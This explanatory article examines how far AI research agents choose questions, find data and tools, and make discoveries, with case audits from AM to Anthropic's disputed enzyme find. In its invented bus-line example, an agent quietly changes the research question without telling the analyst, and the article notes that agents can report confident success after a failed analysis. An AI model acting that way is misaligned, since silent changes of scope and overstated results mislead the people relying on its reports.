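# Can AI agents find their own resources and reach new conclusions?

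## What the question asks, and how a research agent works

A research agent is a computer system that investigates a research question or a whole research area. It searches for papers and data, runs software, sometimes operates laboratory equipment, and writes up what it finds. Today's research agents are built around a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, code and instructions.

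Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, traces them to symbolic programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which used rules of thumb to search for simple numerical laws relating two variables. Human scientists wrote every rule these programs followed. From the 1990s, scientists in many fields adopted programs that learn from data, but each program did one narrow job. AlphaFold, a later example, predicted the shapes of proteins. A language model is less specialised, so the same program can summarise a paper on bus timetables and then write the code to analyse a school register. Jedlička argues that the scientist's part can now shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

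### Four questions in one

The question of whether AI agents can find their own resources and reach new conclusions combines several questions, and the answers can differ for the same system.

- Can the system find what it needs? For a study of schools, that means attendance records, a map of bus stops, a statistics package, and perhaps the official who can release a restricted file.
- Can it reach a conclusion that is new, in the sense that nobody had it before?
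- Can it choose what to investigate?
- Are its goals its own, or does it pursue a topic only because someone instructed it to?

Finding resources, reaching new conclusions and choosing a topic are separate abilities. A program that is given a topic might download every relevant dataset but only confirm what textbooks already contain. Another program, also given its topic, might get all its measurements from a chemist and derive from them a reaction no chemist knew.

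*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) divides the choice of topic into setting the area, formulating a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to report. In the earlier demonstrations it describes, people did the first and last of these. The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, worked in a subfield that its user had specified, and the developers of its successor picked the most promising complete paper to submit. Someone who sees only the submitted paper cannot tell how much selection took place.

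Researchers who build robotic laboratories divide the question in a similar way. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks who chooses the objective on each platform, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work and its breakdowns, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. A laboratory might select and transport its own samples and still need an expert to identify what it produced. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that scales of autonomy measure how little people intervened, not how well the system performed or how important the discovery was.

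### From language model to agent

A language model works on tokens, units of text about the size of a word or a piece of one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the model as a function. It takes in a finite sequence of tokens and gives back a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | all tokens so far)

After the words "The new bus line opened in", the function might assign a high probability to "September" and almost none to "cheese". Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and calls the function again, building a sentence or a computer program one token at a time. Training sets the numbers inside the function, and they normally stay fixed while the system works on a task.

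A bare model is a poor researcher, however good its text is. It can write the address of a dataset but cannot open the dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it stateless because it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything that should influence the next token must be in the input, called the context, which has a maximum length. Liu also points out that the frontier of a field is by definition absent from the training data, so a research system has to learn what it needs as it works.

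The harness is the ordinary software that fills these gaps. It runs the model's actions, keeps its notes and sets its limits. Liu and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) both describe a language-model agent as a model plus a harness. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions that a harness must meet, and argues for each by describing what happens without it. Without a loop that alternates between reasoning, acting and observing, the system answers once and stops. Without an interface to tools, the model cannot perceive or change anything outside its input. If nothing manages the context, old search results and error messages pile up and dilute the useful information. Without controls that work regardless of the model's output, nobody can tell whether the system did what its final message claims.

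That last condition is hard to reconcile with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which leaves reasoning entirely to the model, without the harness checking it. In both accounts, the harness can restrict actions, such as by blocking a forbidden download or cutting off spending, but they differ over whether it should also check the work. In practice, a good deal depends on the kind of work, because software can detect a crashed script far more easily than a badly chosen comparison.

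In this engineering sense, an agent is a language model run in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. "Chooses" means only that the model's output determines which action the harness runs next. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this criterion to distinguish agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model fills them in. Systems called "agents" vary a great deal, and most are not fully autonomous, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes. Stricter definitions of agency require much more than a loop.

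### A bus line and school attendance

Suppose an analyst in a town's education office types one sentence into a research agent: "Does a new bus line raise school attendance?" The town and its figures are invented.

Besides writing the sentence, the analyst picked the model and the harness, switched on web search and a place to run code, and set limits of forty passes through the loop and ten dollars in spending. Many researchers would supply more. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, has the person start with goals, metrics, constraints and a list of approaches already tried. Our analyst gives none of these, so the model will have to fill them in.

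The harness combines the analyst's sentence with standing instructions and a description of each tool, then sends everything to the model as a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same first step in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, whose harness also includes a tool for writing and updating a plan. In the bus-line run, the model first outputs a three-part plan: find out when the line opened and where it stops, find attendance figures for each school before and after that date, and compare schools near the stops with schools further away. The model added the comparison group without being asked.

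The model next writes a tool call, a structured text request that the harness carries out. The request names a tool (the web search) and gives an argument (attendance by school and term, with the name of the town). The harness checks the request against the analyst's permissions, runs the search and appends the results to the prompt. It then sends the model the whole extended prompt, since the model has kept nothing from the previous pass. Bolin points out that each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the text grows with every pass.

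The search finds two sources. The education department publishes average attendance for each school and term, which anyone may download. It also holds records for individual pupils, which researchers can get only by application. The model requests the pupil records, and the harness tries the address and returns a refusal. In its next output, the model revises the plan to use the school averages. This is sensible, but it changes the question from whether children who live near the line come to school more often to whether schools near the line have higher average attendance. A school's average can also change because different children enrol there. No person ordered the change of question, and the harness cannot detect it.

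The run also depended on work people had done beforehand. Teachers took the register, clerks compiled it, and someone put it on a server in a form that software can read. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on agents in science, asks governments to pay for this kind of work, because an agent can use only data that it can reach. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* adds that when a laboratory reports only the hours a system ran unattended, it can hide the human work needed to obtain and assess the result.

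Now the model writes a script to merge the attendance file with the list of bus stops. The harness runs it and returns an error, because the two files spell the schools' names differently. The model rewrites the script to match schools by their official code numbers, the harness runs it again, and this time a table comes back. At schools near the line, average attendance went from 91.0% to 92.4%. At the other schools it went from 91.5% to 92.1%. The script subtracts one change from the other:

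(92.4 − 91.0) − (92.1 − 91.5) = 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 percentage points

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes whatever affected all schools alike, such as a winter with little flu. It measures the effect of the bus line only if both groups of schools would have changed by the same amount without the line, and the arithmetic doesn't test whether that is true. The model's script also had to define "near" (say, within 800 metres of a stop), and the analyst hadn't supplied a definition.

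On a longer job the context would fill up, and the harness would replace the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its agent software that this summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. If the analyst had first asked the system to leave out two schools that merged last year, that instruction could be lost halfway through, and the schools could end up in the results. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness inserts with every request.

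The loop stops when the model produces a reply with no tool call. Here the reply is a short written finding that attendance rose by about 0.8 percentage points more at schools near the new line, which suggests that the line helped. The harness passes this to the analyst along with the cost of the run. If the run had used up its forty passes first, the harness would have ended it with an error and no finding. Stopping normally is weak evidence of success, because a model can write a confident closing message even when its analysis has failed. The analyst decides whether 0.8 points is believable and whether it justifies paying for a second bus line.

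### Verifiers and open-ended tasks

A program could do part of the analyst's checking for her. A verifier is a procedure that scores or checks an output without human judgement. Some verifiers give a score, such as the running time of a piece of code, and others give a verdict. For example, Lean, a formal language for mathematics, comes with a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that return either a pass or a fail. It explains that these are hard to write because they have to accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones, whereas someone solving the task needs only one valid solution.

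A verifier can pass wrong solutions or fail correct ones. Yin and colleagues had to throw out a batch of existing test tasks because the program reading the test output counted skipped tests as passes. They also describe a verifier that failed correct solutions because they used a harmless operation missing from its list of permitted ones. A passing result is therefore only as reliable as the match between what the verifier checks and what people wanted.

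In the bus-line study, a verifier could confirm that the script runs, that the table matches the downloaded file and that 1.4 minus 0.6 is 0.8, but not that the distant schools make a fair comparison. The study is an open-ended task, which means it has no agreed metric of progress and someone must judge what is worth finding and what would count as having found it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write that such tasks involve deciding which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle the question, and when an approach has failed and it is best to start over. An agent cannot make these decisions by trying small changes and keeping the ones that raise a score, because open-ended tasks have no agreed score.

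A small change of wording can turn the same subject into a task with a verifier. If the task is "Predict next term's attendance at these twenty schools with the smallest average error", a program can compare the predictions with the register when the term ends. "Find out something useful about buses and schools" is more open than the analyst's question, because the agent also has to choose the topic.

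A task can be difficult or long without being open-ended. A proof may take a specialist years and still be fully checkable in Lean. Engineers, however, often use "open-ended" for any job whose number of steps nobody can predict, as Anthropic does in *Building effective agents*. Some tasks in mathematics are open-ended and others aren't. Liu divides mathematical research into six stages, and the agents he describes work on two of them, solving a problem and verifying the solution. The other stages include proposing a conjecture worth proving and understanding why a proof works.

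With a verifier, an agent can produce thousands of candidates overnight and keep those that pass, without anyone having to look at the failures. Without one, an expert has to check every candidate or, in the natural sciences, test it with an experiment, which is why Google DeepMind expects checking ideas rather than proposing them to hold science back. Developers can also use verifiers during training to reward a model for outputs that pass, which gives them a direct way to improve it on tasks that have a verifier.

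It also matters for how people learn what agents can do. Kirgis and colleagues grant that automatic scoring makes a test objective, repeatable and cheap. But it covers only tasks whose success people can reduce to metrics chosen in advance. For other tasks, the evidence is expert opinion, and experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree.

A success confirmed by a verifier helps answer some of the four questions more than others. It can be excellent evidence that a system solved a problem, perhaps one that nobody had solved before. It provides very little evidence about whether the system can choose what to investigate, because whoever wrote the verifier had already decided what to look for. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, similarly states that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement. The survey treats fully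 open-ended research as an aspiration and leaves that level off its map of existing systems.

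## How much of a discovery is the system's own work

When an AI system is credited with a discovery, people have usually done some of the work. A discovery requires choosing the question, supplying the data and concepts (including the hypothesis), designing the test, running it, interpreting the result, checking it, and recognizing that it matters. Asking who did each step is more informative than calling the whole project autonomous or not.

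In the bus-line run, the analyst chose the question, and teachers and clerks supplied the attendance figures. The model designed the comparison between near and distant schools, and the harness ran the script. The model then interpreted the 0.8-point difference as a sign that the line had helped. The analyst had to check that interpretation and judge whether it mattered.

Such an audit needs a way to account for human help given before the run. A programmer may have written a rule years earlier, or a biologist may have chosen the only database that contained something to find. We count such help as human work whenever it narrowed what the system could come up with. We also count selection among the system's suggestions, such as when a doctor picks three of thirty suggested drugs to test.

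### Two early programs

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM) looked remarkably independent for a program of 1976. Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and roughly 250 rules of thumb, but no theorem to aim for. Each concept was a record with slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and a number for its worth. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each task by the reasons in its favour and the worth of the concepts involved. It repeatedly carried out the highest-scoring task, which usually added new tasks to the list.

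AM reached the prime numbers by starting from multiplication, which it had already built a version of. One of its rules was to look at the inverse of an interesting operation, which gave it divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors. No number has zero divisors, only 1 has one, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It could not prove either conjecture because it could only try examples.

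In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined Lenat's account of AM and were unsure how much the program had done itself. Lenat had described a very simple program that picked the highest-priority task and applied the rules. But some of the published rules used undefined terms, such as one expression being "similar" to another, so AM's results may have depended heavily on procedures that Lenat never explained. The step from lists to numbers relied on an operation that seemed suspiciously well suited to producing numbers. AM also had a rule that raised the priority of anything its user had recently mentioned, and its user was usually Lenat, who already knew which ideas in number theory would be fruitful.

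In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, published the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown made the more fundamental concession that AM's success depended partly on Lisp, a programming language built around lists. AM (EURISKO's predecessor) made new concepts largely by making small changes to definitions written in Lisp. In Lisp, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the remainders of the lists are equal. Deleting the condition about first items leaves a definition that picks out lists of the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Many short Lisp definitions correspond to sensible ideas in elementary mathematics, so a program that changes them blindly will find good ones quite often. As AM's definitions grew longer, these changes produced good concepts less often, and the program ran out of interesting things to find.

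Lenat supplied AM's concepts through both the hundred records he wrote and the language he wrote them in. AM chose its own next task, which most of its successors did not. But it had no way to determine that the numbers it found with two divisors were already well known as the primes, and it was Lenat who recognised them.

BACON, the law-finding program from the previous section, had much less freedom than AM. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues gave it columns of measurements and a few rules. If a quantity stays constant, report a law. If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, compute their product. Here is how those rules lead to Kepler's third law, with modern figures for a planet's distance from the Sun (D, in Earth distances) and the length of its year (P, in Earth years):

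| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

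BACON can derive Kepler's third law in three steps because someone has already selected the relevant data. The table has no column for a planet's colour, brightness or number of moons. Kepler started from Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky, and had to work out the shapes of the orbits before he had any distances to compare. Yulin Qin and Simon later gave university students the same two columns of figures without telling them what the figures measured, and some of the students found the law within an hour. Simon took this as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem-solving, in that a student or a very small program can find the law once given the right two columns. Later versions of BACON could handle more variables and even propose hidden properties such as mass, but people still chose the experiments that supplied the data.

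### A robot that ran its own experiments

Unlike AM and BACON, the robotic laboratory Adam ran physical experiments. Ross King's group built it at Aberystwyth in Wales. Of all the systems in this section, it came closest to completing the cycle of hypothesis and experiment by itself.

King, Rowland and colleagues described Adam's work on baker's yeast in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Biologists knew that some chemical reactions in yeast must involve an enzyme, but they didn't know which gene produced it. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and databases of genes from other organisms to find yeast genes that resembled genes known to make the missing enzyme elsewhere. For each match, it hypothesized that the yeast gene encodes that enzyme. To test a hypothesis, it grew a strain of yeast that lacked the gene, with and without certain added nutrients, and compared its growth with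 that of normal yeast. Robot arms moved the samples, instruments measured how cloudy each culture had become, and software decided whether the growth curves differed. Technicians restocked the supplies and took away the waste.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and King and colleagues counted 12 as confirmed. They then made two checks that Adam could not make. For one enzyme, they purified the proteins by hand and showed that these catalysed the reaction. They also searched the literature on all 20 genes and found that strong evidence for six of the hypotheses had already been published. Adam had treated those enzymes as unsolved because its database was incomplete.

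Adam worked out those six conclusions itself, and they are correct, but they were already known. The mistake of treating them as new came from data that people supplied, and a person caught it by checking the literature.

An earlier version of the robot had shown some skill at choosing experiments. In 2004 King's group had it choose experiments to work out a yeast metabolic pathway that biologists already understood. It did about as well as people given the same task, and its strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. This is good evidence that Adam could design tests itself. There is much weaker evidence that it could choose its own questions, because every hypothesis it could generate took the form "gene X encodes enzyme Y".

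### Robin and Co-Scientist

Language models removed that restriction. A hypothesis can now be anything a model can write down, and the systems draw on the published literature instead of one database. *Nature* published papers on two such systems in May 2026, after their developers had described both in preprints.

In a 2025 preprint, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues gave Robin, a system from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, the name of a disease. It was dry age-related macular degeneration, in which part of the retina wastes away and people slowly lose their central vision. Robin's agents searched the literature and proposed possible mechanisms for the disease, and a language model compared the proposals in pairs to rank them. Robin pursued a proposal to make one layer of the retina faster at clearing away debris that the light-sensing cells shed. It also suggested a test in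 cultured cells and a ranked list of drugs to try in it.

Scientists at FutureHouse then did the lab experiments. An agent called Finch analysed their measurements and found that Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased the cells' uptake. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the chemical had switched on, and the results pointed to a gene for a pump that moves fats out of the cell. Robin then proposed a second batch of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

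Ghareeb and colleagues credited Robin with every hypothesis, experimental plan, data analysis and figure in the main text. But people chose the disease and ran the experiments, and the researchers acknowledged that Finch needed prompts from specialists to analyse data reliably. The data analysis was therefore less independent than that credit suggests, since a specialist who tells an agent how to analyse an experiment has done some of the analysis. The experiments used cultured cells, so only trials in patients can show whether ripasudil improves eyesight.

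Google's Co-Scientist did less of the work than Robin. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) as a group of agents built on the Gemini model. A scientist writes down a research goal. Some agents generate hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and adjusts their points, as in chess ratings. Other agents combine and rewrite the winners. The points measure how convincing a hypothesis looks to a language model, which is not a direct measure of whether it is true.

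The goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed the system's ranked suggestions and helped decide which to test. Three of the five drugs in the first batch slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, but researchers had already published evidence for drugs in that batch. The second batch had three drugs with no such published evidence, and one of them, KIRA6, worked in the cells. That is a small result, but it is more interesting than the first for judging what the system contributed.

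Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford asked Co-Scientist which regulators of gene activity might drive liver scarring, and it proposed three kinds. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Drugs against two targets that Peltz had picked from his own reading did not help, though two picks by one scientist is a very small sample for comparison.

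Peltz's group posed the question, built the liver tissue, tested the drugs and interpreted the results. Co-Scientist supplied a good hypothesis, which is more than searching the literature but less than finding a treatment for liver scarring.

### A month of chemistry with people on call

Molecule.one, a company that builds automated chemistry laboratories, took part in two projects in 2026 that gave the system more freedom to choose its own subject. In both, the company's Maria software turned ideas into batches of experiments for its robots.

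OpenAI was the partner in the project announced in June. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, the model GPT-5.4 proposed working on a copper-based reaction that drug chemists often use but find unreliable, and suggested that a mild oxidant would help. Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and when chemists repeated 14 representative reactions by hand, 11 did better than before. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, said that scientists wrote the prompts, made small corrections to the procedures, approved the experiments, validated the results by hand and wrote the paper. As evidence of novelty, he cited a database search and four outside chemists. This is a company's account of its own product, but it is unusually specific about who did what, so others can dispute it.

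Google was the partner in the second project, which began on 2 October with its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. The most detailed press account is IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch article. The researchers asked for valuable new reagents that would make new reactions possible, and for a "one-pot" method, in which every step happens in the same container. Three days later the system had a detailed plan to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and so join two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond, a structure that many medicines contain.

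Accounts differ on who proposed removing the nitrogen. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* agrees that the system did, while РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* reports that the researchers set that task. The difference matters a lot for the audit, because in the first version the system chose a research direction within a broad brief, and in the second it was given a well-known hard problem and looked for a solution. The more detailed account is probably the better guide because it also gives the wording of the brief and the three-day wait for an idea, but it and UA.News both rely on the same TechCrunch article, so they are not independent sources.

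On 12 October Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments. Chemists adjusted the plan and robots carried it out. The experiments mostly failed. They produced some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen stayed where it was. Chemists then ran their own tests on the products and found that two ingredients present in almost all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the system had expected.

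One of the 384 experiments had worked, and it happened to lack the incompatible ingredients. The chemists did some confirming work themselves, then asked the system to plan another round that replaced the troublesome ingredient and varied the other conditions. In that round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and in the last round, six of seven one-pot reactions did. By 1 November the teams had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

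The project doesn't settle how much the chemists' diagnosis mattered. The clue was arguably already in the data, since the single success among 384 attempts differed from the rest in the right way. Without the chemists, the system might have found it in the next round, or might have spent another month on the wrong ingredients. But people did make the diagnosis, and the success rate rose sharply afterwards. The teams also reported that the system misread some of the papers it cited, and they don't want to hand over the whole process yet.

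### The disputed enzyme

In the chemistry work, it was unclear how much people helped during the run. It is harder to tell how much help the system had with the enzyme that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026, because that help may have come before the run, through channels that nobody outside the company can inspect.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists normally search genetic databases with programs that sort sequences by features chosen beforehand. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such programs miss sequences whose unusual features nobody thought to list. A person reading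 the sequences might notice these features, but nobody can read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted to know whether a language model could notice them instead.

About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech summary of the technical report, the decisive moment came when a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA next to an odd group of these enzymes, in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The second agent loaded the stretch as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote in its log that the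 stretch was "spectacular" because it could see a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and filed a report for people to review.

The scientists did not mention repeats in the prompt, which is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. But they did ask for undescribed genes beside the enzyme, which was a considerable hint. Biologists already knew that bacterial enzymes of this family often come with a partner protein and RNA encoded at the same place in the genome. By choosing this family and specifying where to look, the scientists had directed the agents to a part of the genome where systems of this general kind are found.

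Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments suggest that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, as in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. This may be the only similarity. Anthropic has not shown whether the enzyme is active, what the system does for the virus, or whether it can edit anything.

Parts of the discovery had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had described such an enzyme in one giant virus, along with the non-coding region beside it. Anthropic adds the repeats, the partner gene and the proposal that the enzyme, repeats and gene belong together.

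Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had known about the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reported his objection that the find matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he said that his group identified the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published them. He said that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators. He also thinks that Anthropic has misread the biology and that the system doesn't resemble CRISPR at all.

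Mestre has two possible explanations and admits that he can't prove either. One is that his material somehow reached the model through training. The other, which he finds more plausible, is that people put more prior knowledge and direction into the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests, as he told CNN in a report that appears in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

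The Insider, a Russian outlet, relays Anthropic's reply from The New York Times in *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. Anthropic says that it knows of no earlier published description of the system, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to those conversations. The first statement doesn't contradict Mestre, who never claimed to have published. The other two contradict his idea about training, but outsiders can't verify them.

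Another possibility is that both groups independently found the same thing in the same data. The viral sequences were in databases, and Mestre's group had analysed the same experimental data from 2022 that, according to Anthropic, the agents located by themselves. Biologists often reach the same result separately. elDiarioAR's report claims that the model could only have got the information from Mestre's private drafts, but that can't be right if anyone who looked at the sequence could see the repeats.

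Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's noticing of the repeated DNA pattern to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This makes it believable that the agent would have flagged the pattern without having seen Mestre's work. This finding doesn't explain why a supervising agent sent it to that stretch of DNA, and a model that had learned from a draft thesis would produce much the same log. A better test would be to rerun the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's first upload. The full prompts and a record of any earlier runs that the team abandoned or adjusted would help test the explanation that Mestre prefers.

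Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that experts at the top of their field had guided the agents. The lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. Such expertise can shape a one-line prompt without being obvious from its wording. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed by the agents, which were given a broad direction and had to judge what was interesting in the data. He also thinks that turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge is most of the work and has barely begun.

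Whether Mestre found the system first is a separate question from whether Claude found it by itself. If Mestre had the system in 2022 and the agents found it unaided in 2026, Claude rediscovered it about as independently as Anthropic claims. But if the model had learned from his drafts, the agents only recognised something he had already described.

### The cases side by side

The audit shows a large change from 1976 to 2026 in the range of hypotheses a system can form, but no steady rise in how much of the work systems did themselves. AM had more control over its topic than Robin did fifty years later, and Adam did its own laboratory work, which Claude could not. In the table, "both" means that people and the system each did a substantial part.

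| Case | Chose the question | Supplied data and concepts | Designed the test | Ran it | Read the result | Checked it | Saw that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | System, within Lenat's starting set | Both; Lenat wrote the concepts and rules | System | System | System | People | Both; AM scored its concepts, Lenat recognised them |
| BACON | People | People | System chose which terms to compute | System | System | People | People |
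| Adam | People | Both; system formed the hypotheses | System | System, with technicians | System | People | People |
| Robin | People chose the disease | Both; system proposed mechanism and drugs | Both | People | System, with specialists' prompts | People | Both |
| Co-Scientist | People | Both; system proposed drugs and targets | People | People | People | People | People |
| Molecule.one and OpenAI | System, from people's prompts | Both | Both | Robots | System | People | Both |
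| Molecule.one and Google | System within a brief, though accounts differ | Both | Both | Robots | Both; people found the fault | Both | Both |
| Anthropic's enzyme | People chose the enzyme family | Disputed | System for the search, people for the laboratory | System for the search, people for the laboratory | Both | People, with the function still unknown | System flagged it; Mestre disputes its independence |

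## How agents find, choose and build tools

Most systems in the previous section worked with resources that people had picked for them. Ross King's group chose Adam's databases, and the analyst in the bus-line run switched on web search and a place to run code. An agent that finds its own resources has to cope when the one it needs isn't among those it was given.

The phrase "tool use" covers five abilities:

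- calling a tool that someone supplied
- choosing the right tool among many
- finding a tool that nobody listed
- installing that tool, and repairing it if it doesn't run
- building a new tool

An agent that calls tools well may still fail whenever it has to install one. Suppose the analyst objects to the rule that a school within 800 metres of a stop counts as "near", because one school is 600 metres from its stop in a straight line but a half-hour walk away, with a river in between. The agent now needs walking distances along streets, but its harness has no tool that computes them.

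### Calling and choosing

Calling a tool is the easiest of the five because the model only has to write a request that fits the tool's description. If the model sends a street address to a tool that takes map coordinates, the tool returns an error message, and the model can correct its request. If the model sends a distance in feet to a tool that takes metres, the mistake is harder to catch because the tool returns a normal-looking answer.

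Choosing a tool gets harder as the list grows, since the descriptions take up context and several tools may sound alike. Many developers therefore keep the list short. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of agents with fixed lists. CRISPR-GPT, an agent for gene editing, has four search tools, and SciToolAgent has more than 500 tools for several sciences. People selected and tested these tools beforehand, so calls to them usually work, but the agents can't do anything their lists don't cover. Di and colleagues gave SciToolAgent and the chemistry agent ChemCrow tasks from fields outside their lists, and neither completed any. The choice of tasks almost guaranteed this result, so it shows the limits of a fixed list but is weak evidence of how good the two agents are.

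### Finding a tool that nobody listed

Much of the software that scientists write is already public on the website GitHub. It is stored in repositories, which are folders of code, usually with some documentation. ToolRosella, the system that Di and colleagues built, starts by searching these repositories.

Its language model turns the user's request into up to five topic phrases and sends them to GitHub's search. The search returns up to 50 repositories, ranked mainly by how many users have starred them. If none looks relevant, the model loosens the query by dropping details that matter to the user but not to the software. For the analyst's problem, it might drop "school" and "attendance" and keep "walking distance along streets". The model then checks whether each candidate has source code, setup instructions and a list of the other software it needs, and whether its functions fit the task.

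Ranking software by stars is a reasonable shortcut, but it favours programs with many users. The best program for an obscure measurement may have only six. A search that takes the top 50 could miss it, and the agent would have no sign of the omission.

### Installing and repairing

Finding the code is often the smaller part of the job. An earlier system, ToolMaker, did not search for code. In *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025), Wölflein and colleagues gave it a repository and a task description. ToolMaker installed the code, wrote a function to carry out the task, and revised the function when test runs failed. It succeeded on 12 of its 15 tasks (80%).

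ToolRosella followed in March 2026 with a much larger trial, on 122 repositories from 35 scientific subfields. It works through each repository in stages:

1. It downloads the repository, reads the code and documentation, and lists the functions that might be useful.
2. It sets up a separate environment on the computer and installs the packages that the repository says it needs.
3. The model writes a wrapper, a thin layer of code that lets an agent call those functions in a standard format.
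4. A checking program compares every function the wrapper refers to with the functions that exist in the repository, because models sometimes invent plausible names.
5. The system starts the wrapped tool and runs tests on it.
6. If a test fails, the model receives the error message, the failed test and the code. It writes a repair plan, and the system generates the wrapper again.

Di and colleagues counted a repository as converted if an agent could call at least three of its functions and get valid output. When they asked GPT-5.3-Codex to write everything in one pass, it converted 10 of the 122 repositories (8.2%). ToolRosella converted 41 (33.6%) before any repairs and 75 (61.5%) after three rounds of repair. Human engineers using Codex converted 110 (90.2%), but they took about 32 minutes per repository on average, while ToolRosella took about seven.

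Of the 81 repositories that failed at first, 61 failed because of missing packages or other problems with the environment. Scientific programs rely on other programs, often in particular versions, and the author may have installed one of these years ago and never mentioned it in the instructions. In 25 cases, Python, the programming language, could not find a module. An error like this can be easy to fix, because the message includes the name of what is missing. It is much harder to fix if the download address no longer works, or if the program depends on settings that existed only on its author's computer, because the repository doesn't contain the information needed.

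The other 20 failures came from errors in the code or at runtime. Some repositories also had no function suitable for wrapping, because their developers expected a person to click through windows or run a notebook cell by cell. Repair resolved 34 of the 81 failures. ToolRosella handles only Python so far, which excludes a lot of scientific software written in R and C++.

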